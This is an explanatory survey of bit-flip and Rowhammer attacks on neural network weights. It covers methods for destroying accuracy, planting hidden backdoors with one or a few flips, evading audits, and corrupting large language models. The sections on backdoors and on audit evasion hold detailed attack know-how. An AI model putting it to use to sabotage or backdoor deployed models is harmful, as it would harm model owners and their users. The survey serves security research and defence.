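Progressive bit search never deliberately revisits an early choice, and it needs more rounds to find more flips. Stutz and colleagues designed an attack that starts from a random selection of at most ε flips, with no more than one per weight, and revises the whole set in every round.

The attack keeps a floating-point copy of the weights. In each round it calculates the gradient and moves every weight in the copy a step in the direction that raises the loss. It then rounds the copy to integers and compares them with the original. Because the attack may alter only ε weights, it keeps the ε that have moved furthest and restores the rest. If a weight it keeps differs from the original in several bits, it flips only the most significant of them. Projected gradient ascent is named for this last operation, the projection, which replaces a forbidden set of weights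 with the nearest permitted one.

A bit that looked useful in round 3 can therefore drop out in round 30. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of flips. Each round took Stutz and colleagues 0.15 to 0.2 seconds, compared with one to two seconds for progressive bit search. The speed matters to defenders who want to run the attack repeatedly during training.

The method often gets stuck. Small steps in floating point are a poor guide to flips that change a weight by half its range, and the attack can settle on a set of bits that no small step improves. On a CIFAR-10 network with 5.5 million weights, the basic version was allowed 320 flips and raised the test error only from 4.9 to 8.5 percent. A targeted version, which pushes every image towards one chosen class, raised it to 91.2 percent with the same number of flips. Stutz and colleagues therefore ran many variants, some confined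 to the first or last layer, with 80 random restarts in all, and reported the worst result.

By this measure their attack was stronger than progressive bit search. With 160 flips it raised that network's error to 91.2 percent, while progressive bit search reached 34.4 percent and needed 320 flips to reach 89 percent. On a version of the network trained to keep all its weights small, 320 flips produced 60.8 percent error with their attack and 25 percent with progressive bit search. Some of this advantage may come from a difference in search effort, since they gave progressive bit search only five restarts.

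These networks withstood far more flips than the dozen or so that ruined the ResNets, partly because they use different normalization layers. The ResNets use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs with averages stored during training. Stutz and colleagues mostly used group normalization, which calculates new averages for each input. When they put batch normalization into the network with small weights, progressive bit search raised its error to 89 percent with at most 160 flips. With group normalization, the same number of flips raised it only to 15 percent.

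### Attacks that need less knowledge

Both searches need some real inputs, which an attacker may not have if, for example, the network processes medical records. *ZeBRA* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) showed how to make substitutes from the network itself. Batch normalization layers store the mean and standard deviation of each layer's outputs during training, which contain some information about the training images.

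ZeBRA starts with random noise and gives each noise image an arbitrary class. It then adjusts the pixels by gradient descent to reduce a combined loss:

total loss = 0.2 × classification loss + 0.1 × mismatch

The classification loss is low when the network assigns the image to its given class. The mismatch is the sum of the squared differences between the stored means and standard deviations and those the images produce. The finished images look nothing like photographs, but the network responds to them much as it does to real ones, so their gradients point to similar bits. The attack then runs progressive bit search on a batch of 64 such images. If that fails to ruin the network within a set number of flips, it makes a new batch. With unadjusted noise, the attack failed even after 40 flips.

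In 50 trials per network, ZeBRA needed on average half as many flips as progressive bit search on CIFAR-10 and about 60 percent as many on ImageNet. The comparison favors ZeBRA because it could discard bad batches, while progressive bit search used one random batch of real images per trial. About a quarter of the progressive bit search trials on CIFAR-10 had not succeeded after 50 flips. The best trials of the two methods needed almost the same number of flips, averaging 9.5 for ZeBRA and 8.6 for progressive bit search on CIFAR-10, and 4 and 3.8 on ImageNet. Synthetic images are thus about as good as real ones, and their main advantage is that the attacker can make as many as they like.

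Those trials still used real images to decide when the network was ruined. When Park and colleagues used synthetic images for that too, the attack tended to stop too early, because accuracy fell faster on synthetic images than on real ones. ResNet-50 kept 12.3 percent accuracy on average instead of dropping below 0.2 percent. A network with 12.3 percent accuracy is still ruined, and an attacker could make a few extra flips to be safe. Networks without batch normalization don't store the statistics used to make the synthetic images, so the method would need another source of information for them.

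An attacker may also not know the network's exact weights. Developers often take a public network, freeze its early layers and train only the rest for a new task. Hong and colleagues adapted VGG16 and ResNet50 this way to recognize traffic signs and flowers. Every erratic weight they found in the frozen layers of the public network was also erratic in the adapted one, as were more than half of those in the retrained layers. An attacker can therefore search the public network for erratic weights and target the same weights in a private network adapted from it.

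An attacker can also damage a compiled model without changing its weights. A compiler can turn a network into a program for one type of chip. The program's machine instructions fix the order of the layers, the length of each loop and the addresses from which it reads data. Flipping a bit in one of these instructions can make the program skip part of a calculation or read the wrong numbers for every input. To find such a bit, an attacker needs to know the code but not the weights, and quantizing the weights doesn't protect the instructions. The attack on Nvidia's cuBLAS library described earlier worked the same way, but altered a shared library rather than a compiled network.

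### From simulated flips to real memory

Rakin, Stutz, Park and their colleagues all simulated bit flips by using a program to change the weights directly. Real attackers can flip bits only in the weak memory cells they find, and Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that real memory would not allow all of the flips they chose. They deliberately assumed a slightly unrealistic attacker to test defences more severely.

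For floating-point weights this hardly matters, as Hong and colleagues found by combining their networks with a published record of weak cells in 12 memory setups. Operating systems allocate memory in 4-kilobyte pages, each of which holds 1,024 32-bit weights. A large network has so many vulnerable weights that each of the 1,024 positions contains one in at least one page. Any weak cell that lines up with a top exponent bit and flips from 0 to 1 is therefore enough. The attacker had to hammer between 4 and 4,679 rows to find one, with a median of 64. At 0.2 seconds per row, that takes between one second and 16 minutes.

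They also simulated a blind attacker against VGG16. Across the 12 memory setups, an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs caused serious damage. The figure was 24 for the memory with the most weak cells and one for the memory with the fewest. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program, because the weights take up most of the program's memory and flips seldom hit anything else.

Quantized networks are harder to attack because the attacker needs a series of flips in particular places. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) carried out such an attack on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory. Its search resembles progressive bit search, but it tests several bits in each layer, ranks them by how much accuracy each flip destroys, and picks the highest-ranked bit that the memory can flip. For a bit to qualify, the attacker's map of the memory must contain a weak cell at the same position within a page that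 flips in the right direction. The search allows one flip per page. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same computer, knows the weights and can read the file that holds them.

Yao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of network and dataset, all with 8-bit weights, and the search reduced every one of them to about chance or below with between 2 and 24 flips. Two speech-recognition networks needed 5 and 7. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 needed only 3 flips despite its 132 million weights, while ResNet-20 needed 21 with 270,000, so size alone says little about resistance. For the ImageNet networks that appear in more than one of these studies, the counts were:

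| Network | Rakin and colleagues, median | Progressive bit search run by Park and colleagues, mean (range) | ZeBRA, mean (range) | DeepHammer, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13 | 8.1 (5–15) | 7.2 (6–9) | 24 |
| ResNet-34 | 11 | 9.5 (4–17) | 5.1 (5–6) | 23 |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | 8.4 (2–30) | 4.7 (4–6) | 23 |
| MobileNetV2 | not tested | 2.7 (1–8) | 1.7 (1–2) | 2 |

The ResNets needed roughly twice as many flips in *DeepHammer* as in the original simulation. The limits of the memory probably account for some of this, but the searches also differ in other ways, and the number of flips varies widely with the images the attacker uses. In both later studies, one or two flips were enough to destroy the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. Park and colleagues attribute this to its structure, in which a step that processes each channel separately is followed by one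 that mixes all the channels, so a single corrupted channel affects every output.

Mapping the weak cells was the slowest part of the *DeepHammer* attack, at about five hours per memory bank, but the attacker can do it in advance. The search took about two minutes. The attack itself took less than 10 minutes for every network, even when a reboot had left the map partly outdated. On VGG-16, a CIFAR-10 network, 13 flips took 66 seconds and cut accuracy from 93.2 to 10.8 percent.

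Yao and colleagues found that unplanned extra flips reduced the damage, so the hammering had to be precise. More than 60 percent of the usable pages had at least two weak cells. To keep the other weak cells from flipping, the team set the data in the hammered rows to differ from the victim row only in the columns of the target bits.

*DeepHammer* had unusually good conditions. The memory had about 600,000 weak cells, an average of 18 for each of the 32,768 bit positions in a page. With so many to choose from, the restriction cost the attacker almost nothing: ResNet-20 needed 21 flips, compared with 20 when the search could pick any bit. To imitate sturdier memory, Yao and colleagues discarded most of the map at random and repeated the search on four CIFAR-10 networks:

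| Share of weak cells kept | Approximate number | AlexNet and VGG-11 | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 60,000 | ruined | ruined | ruined |
| 1 percent | 6,000 | ruined | ruined | 15.75 percent accuracy left |
| 0.1 percent | 600 | ruined | attack fell short | attack failed |

ResNet-20 resists the attack because it is small. Its weights fill fewer than 70 memory pages, so an attacker who cannot flip the most damaging bits has few places to look for substitutes.

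Among the attacks on graphics cards, the 379 flips in *GDDRHammer* are fewer than the smallest sample here, while the 57,247 that *GPUThor* produced on one card are close to the largest sample, which was enough to ruin all four networks. The comparison is rough because GPUs allocate memory differently and both teams hammered only four banks. The direction of the flips also matters. More than 70 percent of the flips that Yao and colleagues selected went from 1 to 0, whereas most of those in *GDDRHammer* went from 0 to 1, so a search on that card would have had to choose other bits.

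### One flip on a graphics card

Lin and colleagues tested the floating-point prediction on real GPU memory in *GPUHammer*. They had eight flips to work with and tried four that went from 0 to 1, against five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight and two hit the mantissa. Lin and colleagues steered the victim's weights onto each weak cell, made 50 attempts per network with the weights shifted by a random distance each time, and reported the worst accuracy:

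| Network | Accuracy before | After the two exponent flips, tested separately | After the worse mantissa flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08%, 0.12% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08%, 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08%, 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04%, 0.10% | 69.84% |

The attack used no gradients and no search. With one of the exponent flips, the best of two attempts removed 20 percent of the networks' accuracy on average, and the best of eight attempts removed more than 99 percent. This fits the simulations, because if 45 percent of the weights are erratic, eight random placements will miss all of them less than 1 percent of the time. The 50 attempts took about half an hour per network. None of the eight flips lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the same attack did no serious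 damage to 32-bit networks. Lin and colleagues expect that hammering more memory would reveal a suitable cell.

Simulations have predicted the damage from a given set of flips well in both number formats. They predict less reliably whether an attacker can make those flips, which depends on the memory, error correction and how predictably the system places the weights. The page-table attacks on graphics cards remove most of these limits, but an attacker with that much access could also overwrite the whole network. They would have a reason to change just a few bits only if they wanted the damage to be hard to notice.

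## Flipping bits to plant backdoors or force chosen errors

A network with chance accuracy gives the attack away as soon as anyone looks at its answers. An attacker who wants people to keep trusting the network needs flips that cause the chosen errors and little else. Progressive bit search only has to raise one loss, whereas a search for hidden errors has to keep two losses low at once:

minimize: loss on attacked inputs, scored against the attacker's class + λ × loss on ordinary inputs, scored against the correct class

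subject to: at most k flipped bits

The attacked inputs can be a single image, every image of one class or, for a backdoor, ordinary images with the trigger added. The ordinary inputs are samples the attacker has collected, from a few dozen to about a thousand in these studies. The number λ sets how much success on the attacked inputs the attacker will give up to protect accuracy on the ordinary ones.

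*Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (Ghavami, Movi and colleagues, 2021) sets a hard limit on how much the loss on ordinary inputs may rise, instead of using λ. In simulation, 30 flips among the 493,648 bits of a small network cut its trained resistance to adversarial examples by 59.9 percent, with negligible loss of accuracy.

The two terms conflict because all inputs pass through the same weights. A flip that makes the network classify hens as geese usually shifts the scores of other birds too. A higher λ rules out flips with large side effects, which leaves fewer useful ones. A larger k reduces the conflict because later flips can cancel the side effects of earlier ones. However, each extra flip needs another weak memory cell in the right place.

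Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, measured the price of the second term. They searched 8-bit ImageNet classifiers for flips that turn every hen into a goose, first with only the hens in the objective and then with both terms:

| Network | Accuracy before | Hens only: flips, accuracy after | Both terms: flips, accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 16.7, 32.1% | 27.3, 59.5% |
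| ResNet-34 | 75.5% | 9.3, 23.7% | 40.3, 58.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 13.0, 1.2% | 45.3, 34.0% |

The attack success rate was 100 percent in every case except MobileNetV2 with both terms, where it was 98.7 percent. Protecting the other classes took 1.6 to 4.3 times as many flips, and ResNet-18 still lost almost ten points of accuracy. MobileNetV2 did worst, which fits Rakin and colleagues' explanation that a small network has less room to satisfy both terms.

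### Misclassifying one class or one image

T-BFA chooses which bits to flip by running progressive bit search in reverse, keeping the flip that lowers the combined loss most in each round. Its ImageNet success rates are based on little evidence, because the test set has only 50 images of hens and the search used 25 of them. Success on all of the other 25 is compatible with a true success rate of about 89 percent.

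On CIFAR-10, which has far more test images per class, the results depended heavily on which classes the attacker picked. In ResNet-20, the attack caused more than 97 percent of source-class images to be classified as the target class for every pair of classes, but accuracy on the other classes ranged from 31 to 88 percent. Most pairs needed fewer than ten flips. Rakin and colleagues also ran the attack on a computer with DDR3 memory. Two Rowhammer flips in VGG-11 caused 98.6 percent of one class's images to be classified as another class and lowered accuracy from 91.6 to 80.6 percent.

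Making a network misclassify a single image takes fewer flips and does less damage. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) changes only the last-layer weights that feed the image's true class and the attacker's target class. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, these weights contain 8,192 bits. The attack treats each bit as a variable that must end up as 0 or 1 and chooses all the values together, whereas T-BFA adds one flip at a time.

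Gradient methods work by small steps, so they can't directly handle variables that must be 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore replace this requirement with two conditions that allow small steps. Every variable must lie between 0 and 1, which confines the whole set to a cube, and the set must also lie on the sphere that passes through the cube's corners. With two bits, the cube is a square and the sphere is a circle, and they meet only at the square's four corners, where both variables are exactly 0 or 1. The solver keeps one copy of the variables inside the cube, a second on the sphere and a third that follows the gradient of the two losses, and it gradually forces the three to match. No theorem guarantees that the solver will converge to a solution, but it did in the experiments.

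Bai and colleagues tested their attack on ResNet-18 with 1,000 ImageNet images, and it succeeded on all of them. It needed 7.4 flips on average and lowered accuracy from 69.50 to 69.41 percent. On the same task, T-BFA needed 24.6 flips and succeeded 79.3 percent of the time, so choosing the bits jointly helped. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues' attack needed 5.6 flips in a ResNet but lowered accuracy by four points. Accuracy probably fell more there because the two altered classes make up a fifth of CIFAR-10 but only a five-hundredth of ImageNet.

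They also varied λ on CIFAR-10 with k fixed at 20. Attack success stayed at 100 percent for every λ below 20. Beyond that, ordinary accuracy kept rising but attack success began to fall.

All these figures come from simulations in which the attacker can flip any bit. The attacker must choose the image in advance, and the network may well classify a new photograph of the same object correctly.

### Designing a trigger along with the flips

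A backdoor removes that restriction and lets the attacker adjust the trigger as well as the weights. If the trigger strongly activates a few neurons, the bit flips don't need to change the weights as much.

The Targeted Bit Trojan, which Rakin, He and Fan published in 2020, flips bits in the last-layer weights of a quantized network. According to *Deep TROJ* (2024), attacks of this kind rank the neurons that feed the last layer by gradient, then flip bits in the weights attached to the highest-ranked ones. The trigger makes those neurons respond strongly, and the altered weights turn their response into a high score for the attacker's class.

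*T-BFA* compares its attack with the Targeted Bit Trojan on an 8-bit ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. The Trojan needed 199 bit flips to reach a 93.9 percent success rate, and accuracy fell from 91.9 to 82.0 percent. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower count for the Trojan, 84 flips on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. It gives 12 for ProFlip, a 2021 attack by Chen, Fu and colleagues that searches for the weights with the greatest effect on the backdoor and progressively flips their bits.

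Neither attack accounts for where the weak memory cells are, so twelve flips found in simulation may be harder to carry out on real hardware than a hundred flips chosen to fall on weak cells.

### One flip per memory page

Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, calculated how much harder. They hammered 128 megabytes of DDR3 memory and found 381,962 weak cells, or 0.036 percent of the total. Two target bits in the same 4-kilobyte page of weights need one physical page with weak cells at both positions. For N physical pages with S bits each, of which n can flip, the chance of finding a suitable page is

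1 − (1 − q)^N, where q = (n/S) × ((n − 1)/(S − 1)) × …, with one factor per target bit

Tol and colleagues used n = 34, with both S and N equal to 32,768. With these values, a suitable page almost certainly exists for one target bit, but the chance is 3 percent for two bits in the same page and 0.003 percent for three. These estimates are optimistic, because 34 was the count in a single page, and the average across the whole buffer was about 12 per page. With n = 12, the chance for two bits falls to roughly 0.4 percent.

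Their attack therefore allows only one flip per page. The last layer of a small network fits into very few pages, so the search has to spread the flips over all the layers. It alternates between adjusting the trigger and the weights, using the two-term objective. In each round it changes only the weights with the largest gradients, at most one per page, and reduces each change to a single bit.

On real hardware, flipping ten of ResNet-20's 2.2 million bits was enough to plant a backdoor. The abstract reports over 89 percent accuracy and 92 percent attack success, while the list of contributions gives 91 and 94 percent. By either set of figures, the network stayed more accurate than it did under the Targeted Bit Trojan, which used 199 simulated flips, and the attack success rate was about the same. One flip per memory page was therefore enough for a comparable backdoor.

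### A backdoor from a single flip

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of flipped bits to one. Their attack, OneFlip, reverses the usual order by choosing the bit first and then building a trigger to suit it.

OneFlip searches the last layer of a network with 32-bit floating-point weights, where each weight connects one neuron to one class score. It looks for a positive weight below 1 in which the top exponent bit is 0 and exactly one of the other seven exponent bits is 0. Flipping that second 0 makes the lower seven bits all ones, which always produces a weight of at least 1 and less than 2. For example, 0.75 becomes 1.5, and 0.1 becomes 1.6. OneFlip never flips the top exponent bit, which attackers prefer when they want to ruin a network, because the resulting weight would be far too large to hide.

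Gradient descent then shapes a faint trigger pattern over the whole image to maximize the chosen neuron's output, with a penalty for visibility. Suppose the neuron outputs 0.1 for an ordinary image and 10 for an image with the trigger. A weight of 1.5 then adds 0.15 to the score of the attacker's class for the ordinary image and 15 for the image with the trigger. The neuron's links to the other classes have smaller weights, so the attacker's class scores highest only when the trigger is present.

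Across four image datasets, OneFlip had an average success rate of 99.6 percent and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 0.06 percentage points. Li and colleagues also tested the trigger and the flip separately. On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone sent 14 percent of images to the attacker's class, and the flip alone sent 10 percent, the rate expected by chance.

Suitable weights are common. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network had 789 among its 5,120 weights, with at least 69 for every class. The other conditions are harder to meet:

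- The attacker knows the weights and has some clean samples (1,024 in the experiments).
- The attacker's program runs on the same machine as the network.
- The memory has a weak cell that lines up with the chosen bit and flips from 0 to 1.
- The attacker can get the trigger into the network's input.

Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low, since many companies keep their models confidential and sharing a machine with the victim may be difficult. Retraining the network for a few more passes through the CIFAR-10 training data also cut the average success rate of the attacker's prepared combinations of weight and trigger to 13 percent. The best combination still worked more than 99 percent of the time, but an attacker who couldn't read the new weights would have to find it by trial and error.

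A single flip can also plant a backdoor in a quantized network. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, also from 2025, introduces SoleFlip, an attack that succeeded 98.9 percent of the time on average, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

### When hammering flips more than the chosen bit

When memory has many weak cells, an attacker can more easily find one in the right place, though others in the same page may flip with it. These extra flips hardly matter if the attacker wants to ruin a floating-point network, but they can spoil a backdoor attack, because one may hit an exponent bit and destroy the accuracy that keeps the backdoor hidden.

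Roy and colleagues tested this on three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules, each from a different manufacturer. They hammered every target page for 500 refresh intervals, after which the same cells flipped each time. OneFlip gave the following results on VGG-16, a 32-bit CIFAR-10 network with 93.3 percent accuracy:

| Module | Share of pages with weak cells | Attack success rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
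| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

OneFlip may work better than the success rates suggest, because Roy and colleagues gave every attack a trigger of the same size in the same corner, whereas Li and colleagues let theirs spread over the image. But the trigger can't explain the lost accuracy, because ordinary images don't contain it. Long hammering probably made the losses worse. A more careful attacker could cause fewer unwanted flips, as *DeepHammer* did by controlling the data in the hammered rows.

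*Don't Knock!* reports the same problem on these modules. Its attack on an 8-bit ResNet-20 called for one flip in each of 45 to 50 pages, but the memory produced 100 to 115 flips. In an 8-bit VGG-16, about 110 planned flips became more than 3,300 on two of the modules. The network stayed accurate, but the backdoor worked only 63 percent of the time.

ROBBIN, the attack that Roy and colleagues propose, treats the unwanted flips as part of the design. It works in four steps:

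1. Map every cell in the memory that flips reliably, with its direction.
2. Score each bit of the network by how much flipping it should help the backdoor, using the gradient and the bit's position in the weight.
3. For each page of weights, add up the scores of all the bits that each physical page would flip, and keep the 20 physical pages with the highest totals.
4. Apply all the flips from each of those 20 pages in software, run the network, and choose the page that raises success most without pushing accuracy below a set minimum.

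The search repeats the last step with additional pages of weights until the backdoor works well enough. The attacker then gets the operating system to load the chosen weights into the chosen physical pages and hammers those pages.

ROBBIN achieved a success rate of about 90 percent on all three modules, with accuracy above 83 percent for both ResNet-20 and VGG-16 in both number formats. In the 8-bit ResNet-20, it used 13 to 16 pages and 70 to 86 flips. ProFlip and OneFlip need far fewer flips in theory, but ROBBIN can use whatever flips are possible in the memory. For a real attack, the number of pages the attacker has to place and hammer measures effort better than the number of flips.

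The bit flips account for only part of ROBBIN's success. Its trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, about a tenth of a 32 by 32 image, and Roy and colleagues optimize its contents. They report that in an intact ResNet-20, the patch alone sends 62 percent of images to the attacker's class with 8-bit weights and 49 percent with 32-bit weights. Flipping bits on the Micron module raised those rates to 95 and 90 percent. The flips also lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy from 90.7 to about 85 percent, a much more noticeable loss than in the simulations.

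The same group later extended the attack to processors with a built-in GPU, which reads the weights from the computer's main memory. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) tested three CIFAR-10 networks in two number formats on one Intel machine. The attack flipped 70 to 1,701 bits and averaged an 88.9 percent success rate with 86.3 percent accuracy.

The attacker has to move the weights after the software has prepared the network for the GPU but before it hands over the memory, and then hammer before the first input arrives. Wang and colleagues pause the victim's program at both moments by sending it a stop signal. Linux normally lets ordinary users send that signal only to their own programs, so the method as described would be hard to use against another customer on a shared server.

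An attacker who can corrupt page tables doesn't have to rely on careful placement. *Deep TROJ* flips bits in the number that identifies which physical page to read, so the network uses a block of weights chosen by the attacker instead of the original.

### Temporary faults that leave a permanent backdoor

The backdoors described so far disappear when someone reloads the network. In 2024, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues showed in *DeepVenom* that flipping bits during training can plant a backdoor that survives reloading. The victim downloads a clean public network, replaces its last layer and fine-tunes it, which means training it further for a new task. The training program reads the corrupted weights, continues training from them and saves the result to disk.

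This attacker can't calculate which bits to flip, because the weights keep changing and the new last layer is unknown. Instead, the attacker fine-tunes several copies of the same public network and searches for bits and a trigger that work in all of them, assuming they will also work in the victim's version. The flips are in the layers before the last one, and they make any input with the trigger produce the same pattern of neuron activity as a genuine example of the attacker's chosen class. The victim's own training teaches the new last layer to recognize that pattern.

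Further training tends to erase a backdoor because the clean data doesn't reinforce it. Cai and colleagues counter this by flipping new groups of bits at several points while the victim fine-tunes the model. Across four architectures and five datasets, a total of 11 to 49 flips gave an average success rate of 97.8 percent and lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percent. The backdoor survived when the victim used a different learning rate from the attacker's or trained for longer.

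The attacker must know which public network the victim started from, have a small sample of similar data and run a program on the same machine throughout the fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues also assumed floating-point weights, fine-tuning of all layers and training on a CPU with DDR3 or DDR4 memory. They did not test the attack on GPUs, which developers usually use to fine-tune large networks.

### Why a test on clean data finds nothing

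An owner is unlikely to detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the second term of the objective makes the attacker's search reject flips that would noticeably lower it. OneFlip lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet network by 0.003 percentage points, or one or two of the 50,000 test images. The test images also don't contain the trigger, so they can't reveal the backdoor directly.

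Attacks on a whole class are easier to spot. Hens make up only 0.1 percent of the ImageNet test set, so misclassifying all of them barely lowers overall accuracy, but measuring accuracy by class would reveal a score of zero for hens. T-BFA's side effects on ImageNet and the five-point accuracy drop that ROBBIN caused in ResNet-20 are also large enough to notice.

However, the owner has to test the running copy to notice them. Most testing happens before deployment, when the weights are still intact. Roy and colleagues point out that a later audit can also miss the attack, because an auditor who loads the network from disk gets a clean copy. Tools that search for hidden triggers won't find any in that copy.

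With *DeepVenom*, the file on disk contains the backdoor, so such tools at least examine the right weights. The network still passes a test on clean data, as can a network with a backdoor that stays dormant until someone quantizes it. Comparing the file with an earlier version doesn't help, because fine-tuning changes the weights anyway and no clean copy of the finished network ever existed.

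## Bit flips in large language models

The image classifiers in the attacks described so far have at most about 140 million weights, while a large language model has billions. The language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A few wrong weights would be a tiny fraction of those contributing to each prediction.

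Experiments that flip many bits give this idea some support. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, flipped 5,000 bits in models of different sizes. A model with 1.5 billion weights kept 4.8 percent accuracy, and one with 70 billion kept 58.4 percent. The test favoured the larger model, though, because 5,000 flips hit a 47 times smaller share of its weights.

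When every bit has the same chance of flipping, a model's size is a poor predictor of how well it tolerates the flips. *Rotated Robustness* describes 1,000 trials on each of four models with 8-bit weights, at a bit error rate of 0.03 percent. A trial counted as a failure if the model's perplexity exceeded 100. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text, and a value of 100 is equivalent to choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion weights, failed two trials. Llama-2-7B, which is about fourteen times as large, failed one, although each trial flipped about 15.5 million of its bits. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as Llama-2-7B, failed 34.

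Size gives no protection against chosen flips. In the same study, progressive bit search, which ranks bits by gradient, pushed eight models with 125 million to 14 billion weights past the same threshold. It needed 2 to 18 flips per model, about as many as it needs for an image classifier.

### One flip within the normal range

The attack in *SBFA* usually needs only one flip. It gives each weight a score:

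score = size of the weight's gradient × largest change that one flip can make

The attack considers only flips that keep a weight between the smallest and largest values in its layer. Such a flip can't change a weight by more than the layer's range, so the search can skip weights with small gradients. It scores the remaining flips, tries the 100 highest-scoring ones on a copy of the model, and keeps the one that lowers accuracy most. In Qwen3-14B, it had to score only 15,569 of 14.8 billion weights, and the whole search took 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

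The main test was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights scored between 53 and 77 percent in bfloat16, and one bit flip reduced each score to zero. With 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test. Gemma3-12B took the most flips, five on one test and seven on the other.

A score of zero is worse than guessing, which would give 25 percent. Answers had to match exactly, so a model that no longer produces one of the four letters scores zero. Each figure is the best of three runs on 100 questions, so it shows what an attacker can achieve with some effort. The number of damaging bits didn't fall with size either. The search found 53 in the 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3, 15 in the 4-billion version and 40 in the 14-billion version. Flips chosen on MMLU also lowered scores on other tasks,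 reducing two models to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The limit on the weight's new value makes the flip harder to detect. Take a weight of 0.5 in float16, in a layer whose weights lie between −1 and 1. Flipping the top exponent bit changes it to 32,768, which an owner who has recorded each layer's normal minimum and maximum can easily find. Flipping the sign bit instead gives −0.5, which is within the layer's normal range. A value as large as 32,768 may also cause a numerical error that stops the program. In one comparison, a gradient search without the limit hit such an error after four flips, while the model still had 73 percent accuracy.

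A range check therefore misses the flip, although a comparison with an intact copy would reveal it, as would the model's useless answers.

### Why one weight can matter so much

The best-supported explanation concerns the numbers that the weights multiply. In each layer,

change in output = input value × change in weight

so a flip does more damage if the input value is large. Language models tend to have a few channels, or positions in the list of numbers passed between layers, with values far above the rest. *Rotated Robustness* shows this in OPT-125M, a small model that failed in 26 of 500 random trials. Narrowing some of those failures down to single bits that could reproduce the collapse led to weights that all multiply the same channel, number 706. Its values reach about 6, while those around it stay within about 0.2 of zero. The same flip therefore disturbs the output about 30 times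 as much there as in a neighbouring channel.

An experiment supports this explanation. Spreading each outlier's value over many channels, with a matching change to the weights, changes a layer's output only by rounding error. After this change, none of the four larger models failed in 1,000 random trials.

The damaging bits in *SBFA* also cluster, and in Llama-3.1-8B many of them lie in a single weight matrix near the start of the model. Even with that matrix excluded, the search found 18 single flips that each ruined the model, most of them in the corresponding matrix one layer earlier. Protecting only the most vulnerable matrix would therefore help little.

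Normalization layers may be another weak point. They rescale the numbers for each token to a standard size and then multiply each channel by a learned weight. One wrong weight affects its channel for every token, and so every calculation that uses that channel. *SBFA* provides indirect evidence. Its 8-bit models keep their normalization weights and biases in 16-bit floating point. When the search could also flip bits in those, one flip was enough in all 14 cases, up from 11. But floating-point weights are easier to damage anyway, so the number format may explain the difference.

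Errors can also build up during an answer, because the model reads its own earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a special risk of language models. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin and colleagues observed it in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where corruption typically appeared within the first few tokens and spread through the rest of the answer. This buildup makes long answers more fragile, but it can't explain the collapse on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter.

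### What a typical selected bit does

*SBFA* reports the most damaging flips it can find. A study from November 2026, *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, instead measured every bit on a list, including the harmless ones. It took the top 64 bits from each of five search methods for each of three language models, which makes 960 bits, and flipped them one at a time. The measure was

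relative accuracy drop = 1 − accuracy after / accuracy before

On MMLU, 747 of the 960 flips caused a drop of less than 10 percent. Another 125 caused a drop of at least 50 percent, and 120 of those were in Mistral-7B. Most of the methods choose bits to flip together, so it isn't surprising that many flips have little effect alone.

MMLU scores understate the damage that bit flips do to Llama-2-7B. The intact model scores 47.1 percent and guessing would score 25 percent, so a model reduced to guessing would show a relative drop of only 47 percent. Of the 64 bits chosen by AttentionBreaker, an evolutionary search, 63 caused MMLU drops between 10 and 50 percent. But 61 of the 64 also raised perplexity above 1,000, so the model could barely predict text.

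The study then flipped the same bits in image-and-text models built on these language models, without a new search. Each model answered 300 open questions about pictures, for which guessing earns very little. The table gives the number of bits, out of 64, that removed at least half of the accuracy. A range covers the three image-and-text models built on each base:

| Base model | Search method | In the language model | In the image-and-text models |
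|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AttentionBreaker | 1 | 64 |
| Llama-2-7B | Progressive bit search | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | AttentionBreaker | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Progressive bit search | 3 | 5–6 |
| Mistral-7B | AttentionBreaker | 62 | 62–63 |
| Mistral-7B | Progressive bit search | 44 | 33–46 |

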